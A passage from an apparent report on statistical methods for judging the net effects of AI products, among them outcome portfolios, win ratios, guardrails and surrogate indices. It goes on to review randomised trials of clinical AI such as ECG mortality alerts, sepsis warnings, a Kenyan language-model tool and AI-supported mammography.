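Trials of these sizes would probably be too small to rely on. If the expected result is exactly at the edge of significance, about half of real trials will fall short of it by chance, so the power is nearer 50% than 80%. The lung and breast models also left out deaths caused by cancer treatment, which an all-cause count is supposed to include. Counting them would make the net benefit smaller and harder to detect.

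The simulation is another reason to suspect that luck exaggerated the fall in total deaths in trials of bowel examinations. A pooled analysis of four such trials, with 458,000 participants, had found a significant fall of 2.5%, but the simulation implied that it would take 1.2 million people to detect one. When a study has low power, a small effect reaches significance only if luck exaggerates it. The trials may have differed from the model, as Heijnsdijk and colleagues point out, but earlier models had also predicted a fall of only 0.5% to 1.2%.

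A non-significant result from such a study is just as hard to interpret. Calculating the trial's power afterwards doesn't help because, as Gan points out, that calculation only restates the result. The confidence interval is more useful because it shows how large a benefit or harm the trial could have missed.

### Testing many outcomes at once

An outcome portfolio avoids some of these problems by measuring several things directly, but each extra outcome raises the chance of a false finding. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) calculates this for an ineffective drug that has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on any one outcome. With ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one appears to improve is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. If false harms count as well as false benefits, the chance is 40%. The increase is smaller when the outcomes tend to rise and fall together.

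The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% threshold for p-values by the number of outcomes. A *p-value* is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. With ten outcomes, researchers would accept only p-values below 0.005. This keeps the chance of even one false finding at 5% or less, however the outcomes are correlated, but it reduces power, so the trial needs about 70% more people to keep 80% power on each outcome.

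In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995), Benjamini and Hochberg argued that this is often stricter than necessary, because a few false findings matter less among many true ones. They proposed limiting the expected share of declared findings that are false. Their procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank *i* with a threshold of 0.05 × *i* / *m*, where *m* is the number of outcomes. Researchers find the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, then declare findings for that outcome and every outcome with a smaller p-value.

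Their example is a trial of two clot-dissolving drugs in 421 heart attack patients, with 15 outcomes after treatment. The five smallest p-values were:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0033 | 0.0100 |
| 4 (deaths) | 0.0095 | 0.0033 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0033 | 0.0167 |

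After a Bonferroni correction, three findings remain significant, on allergic reactions and two aspects of bleeding, but the fall in deaths does not. With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, all four remain significant. According to *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data*, this procedure is proven for outcomes that are independent or positively correlated, and a stricter version handles other patterns. That condition could matter for an AI product, because some of its outcomes may well be negatively correlated, as when an app increases screen time and reduces sleep.

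Corrections for multiple comparisons are meant to prevent claims of effects that aren't there. But when the effect is a harm, the product's maker usually has an incentive to miss it. Suppose a chatbot trial finds more emergency visits, with a p-value of 0.008. Under a Bonferroni correction, this counts as a finding in a portfolio of five outcomes, where the threshold is 0.01, but not in a portfolio of ten, where it is 0.005. A company could therefore hide the harm by adding five unimportant outcomes. It seems better to correct claims of benefit strictly, report possible harms with unadjusted confidence intervals, and treat a worrying result as a reason to collect more data.

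### Averaging the effects

Researchers can also merge the outcomes before testing. They reverse the scale of any outcome where a higher number is worse, divide each outcome by its SD in the control group, and average the results for each person. They then compare this average between the two groups in a single test.

Averaging outcomes works very well when a treatment moves them all in the same direction. Suppose it improves four outcomes by 0.1 SD each, and the correlation between any two of them is 0.2. Detecting the effect on one outcome alone would take about 1,570 people per group. Detecting it on the average of the four would take only about 630, because averaging cancels some of the random variation. However, averaging also cancels real effects that go in opposite directions.

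Consider an invented companion chatbot with these effects, where a plus sign always means better:

| Outcome | Effect (SD) | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood straight after a chat | +0.20 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Time with friends | −0.05 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Willingness to ask a person for help | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Sleep | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| **Weighted average** | | **+0.0125** | **−0.045** |

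The second average is 0.1 × 0.20 − 0.3 × 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.10 = −0.045, so changing the weights alone reverses the sign. It can also change the statistical conclusion. With 2,000 people per group and uncorrelated outcomes, the 95% interval for the equally weighted average runs from −0.018 to +0.043, and the product looks harmless. With the same data, the interval for the second average runs from −0.082 to −0.008, which is a statistically significant harm.

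Equal weights aren't neutral, because whoever wrote the list of measures decided how much each part of life counts. If the company adds a second mood questionnaire that also improves by 0.20 SD, the equally weighted average quadruples to +0.05, although the users' lives haven't changed. Standardising has a similar problem, because there's no reason a tenth of an SD of sleep should matter as much as a tenth of an SD of friendship.

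### Who sets the weights

The maker of a product is a poor choice to rank outcomes, since it knows which ones the product is likely to improve. Independent experts have less at stake, and medicine has ways of organising their opinions. For example, *Win ratio analysis for the 1-year composite endpoint*, a report on a trial of artificial heart valves, used a ranking from a Delphi process, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and see how the others answered. But experts on heart valves know which complications kill patients, and it is less clear who has the expertise to weigh good mood against friendship.

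The people affected have the best claim to decide which trade-offs are acceptable. Before anyone sees the results, researchers can ask users which trade-offs they would accept. But users will disagree. A housebound widower and a popular 15-year-old could reasonably want different things from the same chatbot, and an average of their answers might suit neither. People who never chose the product, such as a user's children, also have a claim.

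Evaluators therefore have good reason to publish each effect separately, with its interval and without weights, so that readers can apply their own weights. When a drug trial combines several events into one outcome, the FDA similarly wants researchers to examine and report every component. The drawback is that whoever decides whether to release or withdraw the product must still weigh the effects against each other, and will do so with unstated weights if none are published.

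A reasonable compromise is to publish all the effects, the weights behind the decision, and the point at which the decision would change. In the example above, if the other three weights keep their proportions of 3 to 5 to 1, the average turns positive once mood gets more than about 27% of the total weight. A reader who thinks mood deserves less can see that the product fails by their standards without choosing an exact weight.

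### Ranking outcomes with the win ratio

Doctors often agree that death is worse than a hospital stay but not on how much worse. Most heart trials use a composite outcome, which treats the two alike and counts only each patient's first event. The FDA cites a kidney trial whose composite included death, kidney failure and a doubling of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly. Doubled creatinine made up 52% of first events. If a patient's creatinine doubled and the patient later died, the composite did not count the death. The FDA also warns that a treatment could improve a composite by preventing its mildest events while making the most serious one more common.

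Pocock, Ariti and colleagues (2012), in *The win ratio*, introduced a method that needs only a ranking. *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, a later review, sets out the simplest version:

1. Pair a treated patient with a control patient, and consider only the period when researchers were following both.
2. If either died in that period, the one who lived longer wins.
3. If neither died, the one who stayed out of hospital longer wins.
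4. If neither went to hospital, the pair is a tie.

The win ratio is the number of pairs in which the treated patient won, divided by the number in which the control patient won. *Hierarchical composite outcomes in acute ischaemic stroke with large infarct* applies it to a trial in which some stroke patients had the clot removed through a catheter as well as the usual treatment. The ranking was death, then disability, then serious adverse events, then quality of life. Pairing every treated patient with every control gave 16,000 comparisons, of which the treated patients won 9,666 and lost 6,018. The win ratio was 1.61, with a 95% interval from 1.19 to 2.18.

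The win ratio leaves out ties, which makes it misleading when events are rare. In *Win statistics applied to registry-based randomized clinical trials*, a reanalysis of five heart trials, 75% to 92% of pairs tied. One trial had a win ratio of 1.40 with 88% ties, so treated patients won about 7% of pairs and lost about 5%. The *win odds*, which give each side half of the ties, were only 1.04. In a trial of a chatbot's effect on suicide, nearly every pair would tie.

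Ranking death first doesn't guarantee that deaths decide the result. *The efficacy of finerenone on hierarchical composite endpoint analysed using win statistics* reports a win ratio of 1.17 for a heart failure drug, with treated patients winning 17.8% of comparisons between patients and losing 15.2%. Of that 2.6-point margin, deaths from heart and circulatory causes contributed 0.6 points, hospital stays 1.3 and urgent visits 0.7. The win ratio also ignores the size of each win. Outliving another patient by a day in great pain counts the same as outliving them by five good years.

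### Life years and wellbeing

Health economists make the trade-off between length and quality of life explicit with the *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY). They multiply each year of life by a number from 0 (as bad as being dead) to 1 (full health), so ten years at 0.7 count as seven QALYs. The wellbeing-adjusted life year, or *WELLBY*, is one point of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. It suits AI products better because it can cover loneliness or boredom as well as illness.

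Both units combine death and everyday life in one sum, which none of the methods above can do, but the results can be uncomfortable. Suppose the crisis feature above reaches a million people and cuts suicides by 10%, preventing about 14 in a year. If each person saved lives another 40 years with a life satisfaction of 7 out of 10, and 0 is as bad as death, the benefit is about 3,900 WELLBYs. A fall of 0.004 points in the million users' average satisfaction over the same year would cancel this benefit.

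Nobody could rule out such a small fall, because a survey would need around 4 million people per group to detect it if the SD of life satisfaction is 2 points. The sum also depends heavily on assumptions, such as the point at which life is no better than death. Some researchers place that point at 2 instead of 0, which lowers the value of each life saved by more than a quarter. Many people would also reject the idea that a slightly less satisfying year for everyone else could outweigh 14 deaths.

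### Guardrails

Evaluators can avoid exchange rates between outcomes by setting limits. A *guardrail outcome* need not improve, but it must not worsen by more than a stated margin. Statisticians check this with a *non-inferiority test*, which reverses the usual burden of proof. They assume the harm is at least as large as the margin, and the product passes only if the data rule that out. To pass, the worse end of the confidence interval must fall inside the margin.

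With a margin of −0.05 SD, three invented results would come out like this:

| Estimated effect (SD) | 95% interval | Ordinary test | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | −0.04 to +0.02 | No significant difference | Pass |
| −0.01 | −0.08 to +0.06 | No significant difference | Fail |
| −0.03 | −0.045 to −0.015 | Significantly worse | Pass |

The second product fails because its trial was too small to exclude a serious harm. In an ordinary test, a company benefits from running a tiny trial because it will find no significant harm. The guardrail removes that incentive. The third product does some harm, but less than the evaluators had agreed to accept.

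If the product has no effect on the outcome, a trial needs about 6,270 people per group for an 80% chance of passing at a margin of 0.05 SD, the same number needed to detect an effect of that size. The companion chatbot's trial had 2,000 per group. Its interval for each outcome extends about 0.06 SD either side of the estimate, so the product fails on friends, help-seeking and sleep, even though the estimate for sleep is exactly zero.

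Rare deaths are mostly impractical as guardrail outcomes because even very large trials record too few of them. At the national suicide rate, a trial with 100,000 people per group would have about 14 suicides per group each year. Even if the product were harmless, a one-year trial of that size would have an 80% chance of ruling out a near-tripling of the rate, and a lower chance of ruling out any smaller increase.

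Requiring a product to pass every guardrail makes failure by bad luck more likely, but doesn't create extra false positives. If a harmless product has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it has only a 59% chance of passing them all. The FDA describes the same loss of power in drug trials that must succeed on both of two outcomes.

The margins are value judgements too, since setting one means deciding how much harm someone else should put up with. Harms that each fall within the margin can also add up. A company that releases ten updates, each of which reduces users' sleep by 0.03 SD, could pass the guardrail ten times and leave its users 0.3 SD worse off. It could measure the total by keeping some users on the original version for a long time.

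### When a surrogate can stand in

Many of the outcomes in a portfolio are themselves surrogates, because the real ones take years. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate must do if researchers are to trust a test on it in place of a test on the true outcome. His definition leads to four criteria:

1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true outcome.
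3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. Among people with the same value of the surrogate, the true outcome no longer depends on who had the treatment.

The fourth criterion is the most demanding, because it requires the whole effect to pass through the surrogate. The heart drugs in CAST met the first and third criteria but failed the fourth, because they killed people in a way that the count of extra heartbeats didn't reflect. Any other countervailing harm that bypasses the surrogate also violates the fourth criterion.

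Checking the fourth criterion is awkward because researchers need data on the true outcome, which they hoped to avoid collecting by using a surrogate. They also have to compare people who ended up with the same surrogate value, and randomisation doesn't make those people alike. Someone who is cheerful with a chatbot's help may differ in many ways from someone who is equally cheerful without it. A surrogate that meets the criterion for one drug may also fail it for another drug with a different side effect.

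Economists have since tried using several surrogates at once. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and two co-authors proposed the *surrogate index*, a prediction of the long-term outcome from a set of short-term ones. Researchers fit the prediction formula to a dataset that contains both kinds of outcome, even if nobody in it had the treatment. They then apply the formula to everyone in a short trial and compare the average prediction in the treated and control groups. Using data from a Californian job-training experiment, Athey and her co-authors showed that employment over the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect over nine years.

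The index needs a version of Prentice's fourth criterion, in which the whole effect on the long-term outcome passes through the short-term outcomes taken together. This is more plausible with ten measures than with one. The short-term outcomes must also predict the long-term outcome in the same way in both datasets, and this second assumption is shaky for new technology. Evenings spent in conversation may have predicted close friendships in a 2015 survey, when the conversations were with people, but may not predict them when the conversations are with an AI system.

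An invented example shows how a harm gets past the index. Suppose that, in existing data, people whose mood is 1 SD higher after a month are 0.5 SD more satisfied with their lives a year later. A chatbot raises mood by 0.20 SD, so the index predicts a gain in satisfaction of 0.20 × 0.5, or 0.10 SD. But the chatbot also makes users less willing to ask other people for help, and this lowers their satisfaction by 0.15 SD without affecting their mood in the first month. The true effect is:

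**0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05 SD**

The effect estimated from the index has the wrong sign, and a larger trial would only make researchers more confident in it. Adding a measure of help-seeking to the index could fix this, but only if someone thought to include it. The danger is greater if a company uses the index to choose between hundreds of versions of a product, because the chosen version will tend to be one that moves the surrogates a lot, and some ways of moving them don't improve people's lives.

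### Severe harm to a few people

Several of these methods compare averages, and an average can improve while a few people are badly hurt. Suppose a chatbot raises the wellbeing of 99.5% of its users by 0.05 SD and lowers that of the other 0.5% by 3 SD, which for most people would mean a crisis. The average effect is 0.995 × 0.05 − 0.005 × 3, or about +0.035 SD. A trial with 13,000 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting this benefit, and the researchers could truthfully report that users were better off on average.

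The same trial could have found the harm by counting crises. If 1% of people would be in crisis without the chatbot and 1.5% with it, detecting the difference would take about 7,700 people per group. A 3 SD decline is a huge change for the person who suffers it, but the extra crises lower the group's average by only 0.015 SD, which would take about 70,000 people per group to detect. Evaluators should therefore decide in advance what counts as a severe outcome and report how many people in each group had one, as well as the average.

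Even this count is a net figure. A rise from 1% to 1.5% could mean that the chatbot caused a crisis for one user in 200 and prevented none. It could also mean that the chatbot prevented every crisis that would have happened without it and caused one for a different 1.5% of users. Researchers can't tell which happened from a trial, because they can't observe the same person both with and without the chatbot. Comparing groups they chose beforehand, such as teenagers or people with a history of depression, may show which groups are harmed, but each comparison includes fewer people and so has less statistical power.

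Very rare harms may not appear in a trial. If none of 3,000 users has a particular severe reaction, the upper 95% limit for its true rate is still about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 10,000 of a product's ten million users would have the reaction.

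## Trials of AI in clinical care

Most trials of clinical AI have measured whether the software changed what doctors did, and few have measured what happened to patients, even though hospitals ought to be the easiest place to count every outcome. Many hospital patients are at high risk, and staff already record deaths and admissions.

### What the trials measure

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine studies, six of them randomised, in which an AI system gave its output to staff who were still treating the patient. Eight of the studies covered 110,452 patients in total, and the ninth tested 50 doctors on written cases. The systems fairly consistently improved the care they were meant to improve. For example, staff gave antibiotics sooner, and doctors diagnosed weak hearts in more patients.

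Five of the eight patient studies reported deaths, and a sixth counted the days patients spent alive and out of hospital. Four of the five found fewer deaths, but only one of those four was randomised. None of the results in Taj and colleagues' table come from asking patients how they were. No study had named harms as an outcome in advance, and only some discussed unnecessary antibiotics, extra tests or staff growing tired of alerts.

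Heart and stroke care has more trials and much the same pattern. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 randomised trials, of which 22 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Only three had what the reviewers call a hard clinical endpoint: death from any cause, a new stroke or heart attack, or the return of an irregular heartbeat. AI shortened procedures in all six trials that measured how long they took. One trial, of automated phone calls to 84 people with an irregular heartbeat, used a quality-of-life questionnaire and found no clear effect. An earlier review of 11 trials, *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (Hadida Barzilai, Sudri and colleagues, 2025), found none that asked patients about their health.

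| Review | Studies | Main outcome was death from any cause | Main outcome came from patients' own reports | Harms named as an outcome in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taj and colleagues | 9 | 4 (1 randomised) | 0 | 0 |
| Ong and colleagues | 31 | 1 | 1 | Not counted |
| Hadida Barzilai and colleagues | 11 | 1 | 0 | Not counted |

The one randomised trial in the third column is the same trial in every row.

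The number of patients can make this evidence look stronger than it is. The 31 trials included almost 1.7 million people, but 92% of them were in a single British trial of AI stethoscopes. That trial's main outcome was new diagnoses of heart failure, and the stethoscopes didn't increase them.

A more informative trial tested decision support for 21,603 stroke patients in China. Over three months, the system cut the combined rate of new strokes, heart attacks and deaths from vascular disease by 26% (95% confidence interval 7% to 42%). Patients care about these outcomes, but the measure leaves out gut bleeding, a known side effect of some drugs that prevent strokes, so it would miss any increase in that harm.

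### The Taiwanese electrocardiogram trial

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through sensors on the skin. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of a model that uses this recording to predict whether a patient will soon die. The trial involved 39 doctors and 15,965 patients in emergency and internal medicine. The patients' average age was 61, and they needed an ECG for various reasons, including routine checks before surgery (Merschel, 2023, *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?*).

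Chance assigned each patient to the alert group or to usual care. For patients in the alert group, the system worked like this:

1. Staff uploaded the ECG to the hospital's computer system, and the model gave it a risk score.
2. If the score was higher than 95% of scores in an earlier reference population, the doctor received a text message within minutes. About 10% of the hospital patients crossed this threshold, because they were sicker than the reference population.
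3. The doctor decided what to do. The researchers had asked doctors to take the alerts seriously, but did not prescribe any treatment.

Doctors could also see the low-risk results, but received no message about them. In the control group, doctors read the ECGs without the model.

After 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died from any cause, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The *hazard ratio*, which compares two groups' death rates over the whole follow-up, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). Among patients with high-risk ECGs, it was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). The cardiologist Eric Topol reports 7 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients, and a p-value of 0.026 for a difference between the high-risk and low-risk groups.

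These figures are enough to reconstruct roughly where the benefit was. The table assumes that exactly 10% of patients were at high risk.

| Deaths per 1,000 patients within 90 days | Usual care | Alerts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients, from heart disease | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| High-risk patients, from other causes | 21 | 16 | −5 |
| All other patients, from any cause | 20 | 20 | 0 |
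| Everyone, from any cause | 43 | 36 | −7 |

Over two-thirds of the prevented deaths were not from heart disease, even though the alert was based on an ECG, a heart test. Counting only cardiac deaths would have missed most of the benefit. The model seems to detect severe illness in general, since a high-risk ECG in the control group also predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

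The trial also succeeded because a tenth of the patients accounted for over half the deaths in the control group, and those were the patients whose care the alert could change.

### Rival explanations for the benefit

The true benefit may be smaller than 17%. Detecting a fall from 4.3% to 3.6% with 80% power requires about 12,100 people per group, and this trial had about 8,000 per group, so chance may have exaggerated the effect. The size of the fall in cardiac deaths among high-risk patients, from 2.4% to 0.2%, is especially uncertain because it is based on one or two deaths in the intervention group and nearly 20 in the control group. The hazard ratio was 0.07, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.56.

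The prediction may also have mattered less than the attention that followed it. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, and Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who was not involved, told Merschel that closely watched patients tend to do better anyway. The control group had no alerts, so the trial can't separate the effect of the model's predictions from the effect of telling a doctor to look again at a sick patient. A third group, with alerts triggered by a simple score based on age and pulse, could have settled this. Chin Lin, who led the research, says the patients who gained most were those whose illness was less obvious. If so, the model's predictions probably contributed, though a simple score might also have identified some of those patients.

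For a hospital deciding whether to use the system, it doesn't matter much whether the prediction or the attention saved lives, as long as its own doctors respond in the same way. But the doctors in the trial knew they were being studied and had been asked to take the messages seriously, so they may have responded better than doctors who have received such messages for years.

Thirteen of the researchers could profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use the software. This probably did not affect the count of deaths much, but it is a good reason for an independent group to replicate the trial.

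The closest trial so far is by some of the same researchers. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested an ECG alert for hearts that pump weakly. Taj and colleagues report that among 13,631 hospital patients, the alert raised new diagnoses from 1.1% to 1.5%. Deaths from any cause within 30 days were 4.3% with the alert and 4.5% without it, with a hazard ratio of 1.00 (0.84 to 1.17). This shows that an ECG alert can improve diagnosis without a detectable effect on survival, but it doesn't refute the mortality trial, because the alert had a different purpose and the follow-up was shorter. The diagnostic result is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers changed the definition of their main outcome and updated the trial registry after they had finished collecting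 data.

### Patients the alert did not flag

Spending extra time with flagged patients leaves doctors less time for everyone else, and intensive care beds are limited. Lin told Merschel that low-risk patients had similar outcomes in both groups, and took this as a sign that the AI may not be a risk to them.

Patients in both groups shared the same 39 doctors and presumably the same beds, which weakens the comparison. If the alerts drew staff away from low-risk patients, they would have done so in both groups, and comparing the groups would not reveal it. Sharing doctors and beds could also have exaggerated the main result. A severely ill control patient without an alert may have lost a bed to a similar patient with one, which would widen the gap in deaths without saving any lives overall.

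Still, neglect of other patients is unlikely to have cancelled the whole benefit. In the table, alerts prevent 7 deaths per 1,000 patients, and 20 deaths occur among the 900 patients who were not flagged. Deaths in that unflagged group would have to rise by about a third to cancel the gain, which is hard to believe. A 5% rise would add one death, offsetting a seventh of the benefit. Ruling out a rise of that size would take about 280,000 unflagged patients per group, and the trial had around 7,200.

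A better design would randomise whole hospitals or wards and count deaths among all their patients, whether or not the AI flagged them. This would need many hospitals, but the data would cost little to collect.

The alerts may have harmed the flagged patients too. About three-quarters of them would have survived for 90 days without an alert, and intensive care can lead to infections, delirium and invasive procedures. A count of deaths includes these harms only when they are fatal.

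### Hospital early-warning and sepsis alerts

Other hospital alerts seem to save lives at about the same rate as the Taiwanese one, but nobody randomised the patients. Taj and colleagues describe three such studies:

| System | Who the researchers compared | Difference in deaths (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Advance Alert Monitor, 19 hospitals | Patients whose risk score crossed the alert threshold, at hospitals with and without the system | 16% lower within 30 days (10% to 22%) |
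| TREWS, 5 hospitals | Patients with sepsis whose alert a clinician did or did not confirm within three hours | 18.7% lower in hospital (9.4% to 27.0%) |
| COMPOSER, 2 emergency departments | Patients with sepsis after the system's launch, and a forecast based on earlier patients | 17% lower in hospital, or 1.9 percentage points (0.3 to 3.5) |

The Advance Alert Monitor study is the most convincing. The system scored patients every hour, and nurses working remotely reviewed the scores and called a rapid response team if they were worried. Hospitals introduced it at different times, so the researchers could compare 15,487 hospital stays with the system to 28,462 without it during the same period. The main weakness is that the order was not random. Hospitals with better computer systems or more staff may have gone first, and might have had fewer deaths anyway. The COMPOSER study had no comparison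 hospitals from the same period, so anything else that improved sepsis care after the launch would make the system look more effective.

The TREWS comparison is the least reliable, although it had the largest estimated effect. Every patient in it had an alert, so it can't show what would have happened without one. It also groups patients by how their doctors responded to the alert, which wasn't random.

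Suppose that 1,000 patients with sepsis trigger an alert. Half have an obvious infection and a 10% risk of death. The other half have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk. Doctors promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the confusing ones, and confirming an alert has no effect on anyone's survival. The results (all invented) would look like this:

| | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
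| Obvious cases | 400 patients, 40 deaths | 100 patients, 10 deaths |
| Confusing cases | 200 patients, 40 deaths | 300 patients, 60 deaths |
| Total | 600 patients, 80 deaths | 400 patients, 70 deaths |
| Death rate | 13.3% | 17.5% |

Confirmation appears to cut deaths by 24%, although it has no effect. The TREWS study adjusted for differences between patients, which helps if the records capture those differences, but they may not show that a case was confusing. The estimated benefit could also be too low, if doctors respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death.

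The Taiwanese trial avoided this problem. It also compared patients within a high-risk group, but it identified that group from ECGs before any doctor responded and randomly selected which patients' doctors got the message.

Both sepsis studies counted only deaths in hospital. That is not quite all-cause mortality, because a patient who goes home and dies a week later counts as a survivor. This omission matters more if an intervention also shortens hospital stays, as prompt confirmation of TREWS alerts appeared to do.

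A bigger gap is that all four sepsis studies in the review, including two randomised trials, analysed only patients who had sepsis. About 80% of COMPOSER's alerts were for people without sepsis. Some of them may have had blood tests or antibiotics they didn't need, and the results don't include any harm to them. An all-cause evaluation would include everyone the system monitored, or at least everyone it flagged.

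The two randomised sepsis trials were too small to detect a difference in deaths. In the Thai trial, with 574 patients, the AI system increased the share who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The American trial, with 598 patients, used a better outcome, the number of days each patient spent alive and out of hospital during the next 28. The median was 24.1 days with the alert and 22.5 without it. Death, a long stay and a return to hospital all reduce this number, whatever their cause, and a trial needs far fewer patients to detect a difference in it than to detect a difference in deaths. More trials of hospital AI should probably use this outcome.

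### A language model in Nairobi clinics

Most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so the problem of rare outcomes is especially severe in primary care trials. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in Kenya, has tested AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to check a clinician's notes during the visit. According to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a green signal means the notes look fine, yellow offers advice on a small problem, and red warns of a serious one.

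Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), a team from Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, first compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Devex reports that visits with the tool had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

The next step was a randomised trial that measured patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomised 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often treat patients without a doctor. Randomising clinicians instead of patients meant nobody had to switch the tool on and off between visits. The main outcome was expert-assessed treatment failure within 14 days, a composite of events such as death or unresolved symptoms.

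Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the 16 clinics. At the largest clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401. Adjusting for this is reasonable, and the estimate favoured the tool at 14 of the clinics. But NPR reported the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw failure rate was higher with AI.

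The broadest outcome, death or a hospital stay for any reason, occurred in 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it. The interval for the odds with the tool runs from 70% lower to 94% higher, so the trial could have missed a large benefit or a near-doubling of serious events. Independent reviewers judged that the tool had caused none of these events, but their judgement has the same weakness as a doctor's decision about a cause of death. If a green signal falsely reassures a clinician, who then sends a sick child home, the harm may be very difficult to trace to the software.

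Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe, but they also warn that the lack of a difference is not evidence of equal safety and note that they set no non-inferiority margin in advance. The warning is a more accurate summary of the data than the claim of safety. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in treatment failures. That is 15 times as many as this trial analysed.

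The other results show that a process measure can be a poor measure of a patient's health. Experts were considerably more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the officer had used AI Consult, but the trial found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use, treatment for high blood pressure or referrals of malnourished children. AI Consult checks the notes, so better notes are close to what it is designed to produce. Better notes may still lead to better health, but 14 days is a short time to detect an improvement, and too short to learn whether clinicians lose skills by relying on the tool.

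A survey of 826 patients found equal satisfaction in both groups. This is one of the few patient-reported results in any trial of clinical AI. The tool cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower with it, so even a small health benefit would justify using it. The trial used GPT-4o, which is well behind current models. A newer model may give better advice, but a trial of it would be no better at detecting an effect on deaths unless the effect was much larger.

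### AI-read mammograms

The Swedish MASAI trial is much larger and used a narrower outcome. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, tested a system that assigned each scan to one or two readers and highlighted suspicious areas. The trial randomised 53,043 women to this approach and 52,872 to the usual two readers, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

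The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening fails to detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The trial tested for non-inferiority, meaning that the rate with AI could not exceed the rate without it by more than an agreed margin. AI met this standard and reduced the radiologists' workload.

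The data rule out a large increase in interval cancers with AI but don't establish a reduction. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, and a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Some reports still claimed a reduction, including ecancer, which wrote that AI reduces later cancer diagnoses by 12%.

Interval cancers were also about the broadest outcome in the trial. The others that The ASCO Post lists are the characteristics of those cancers and the accuracy of screening in different groups of women. All concern breast cancer, and none is a count of deaths. This was a sensible choice, because an effect on deaths would be very hard to detect. If screening prevents one breast cancer death per 1,000 women, as in the Swiss figures from the debate over screening, and AI made it a tenth more effective, breast cancer deaths would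 fall from 4.0 to 3.9 per 1,000. It would take about 6 million women per group to detect that difference in breast cancer deaths, and over 60 million to detect it in total deaths.

The accuracy figures are a less suitable substitute for deaths because they don't account for overdiagnosis. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, was higher with AI. But finding harmless tumours also raises sensitivity, even though the women may have surgery they didn't need. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups according to epocrates, so AI caused no more false alarms. Specificity doesn't account for overdiagnosis either, because a woman with a harmless tumour counts as having cancer.

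Interval cancers are a better guide, because finding harmless tumours doesn't reduce them. If AI keeps finding more cancers at screening but interval and advanced cancers don't fall, overdiagnosis is a likely explanation. ecancer reports fewer aggressive and advanced cancers over the following two years among women who had AI-supported screening, which suggests that at least some of the extra detections were useful. Researchers could learn how many by comparing the total number of cancers and operations in each group over several screening rounds.

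## Experiments that change what a feed shows

A social media company can randomise millions of users at almost no cost and record every tap, but its servers don't record how those users are doing. Most company experiments therefore measure only what people did on the app. In a few experiments, researchers have also surveyed users or followed them after the change ended. In several of these, the same change looked like a success on one outcome and a failure on another.

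### Ranking by predicted engagement

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe the ranking system of one of China's largest short-video apps, which has over 400 million daily users. Each time someone asks for more videos, the system works like this:

1. It narrows billions of videos down to several million candidates.
2. It predicts how this user would respond to each one, such as how long they would watch and whether they would like or share it. The predictions draw on the user's past behaviour, the video's features and details such as the time of day.
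3. It combines the predictions into a single score, using weights that reflect the company's business goals.
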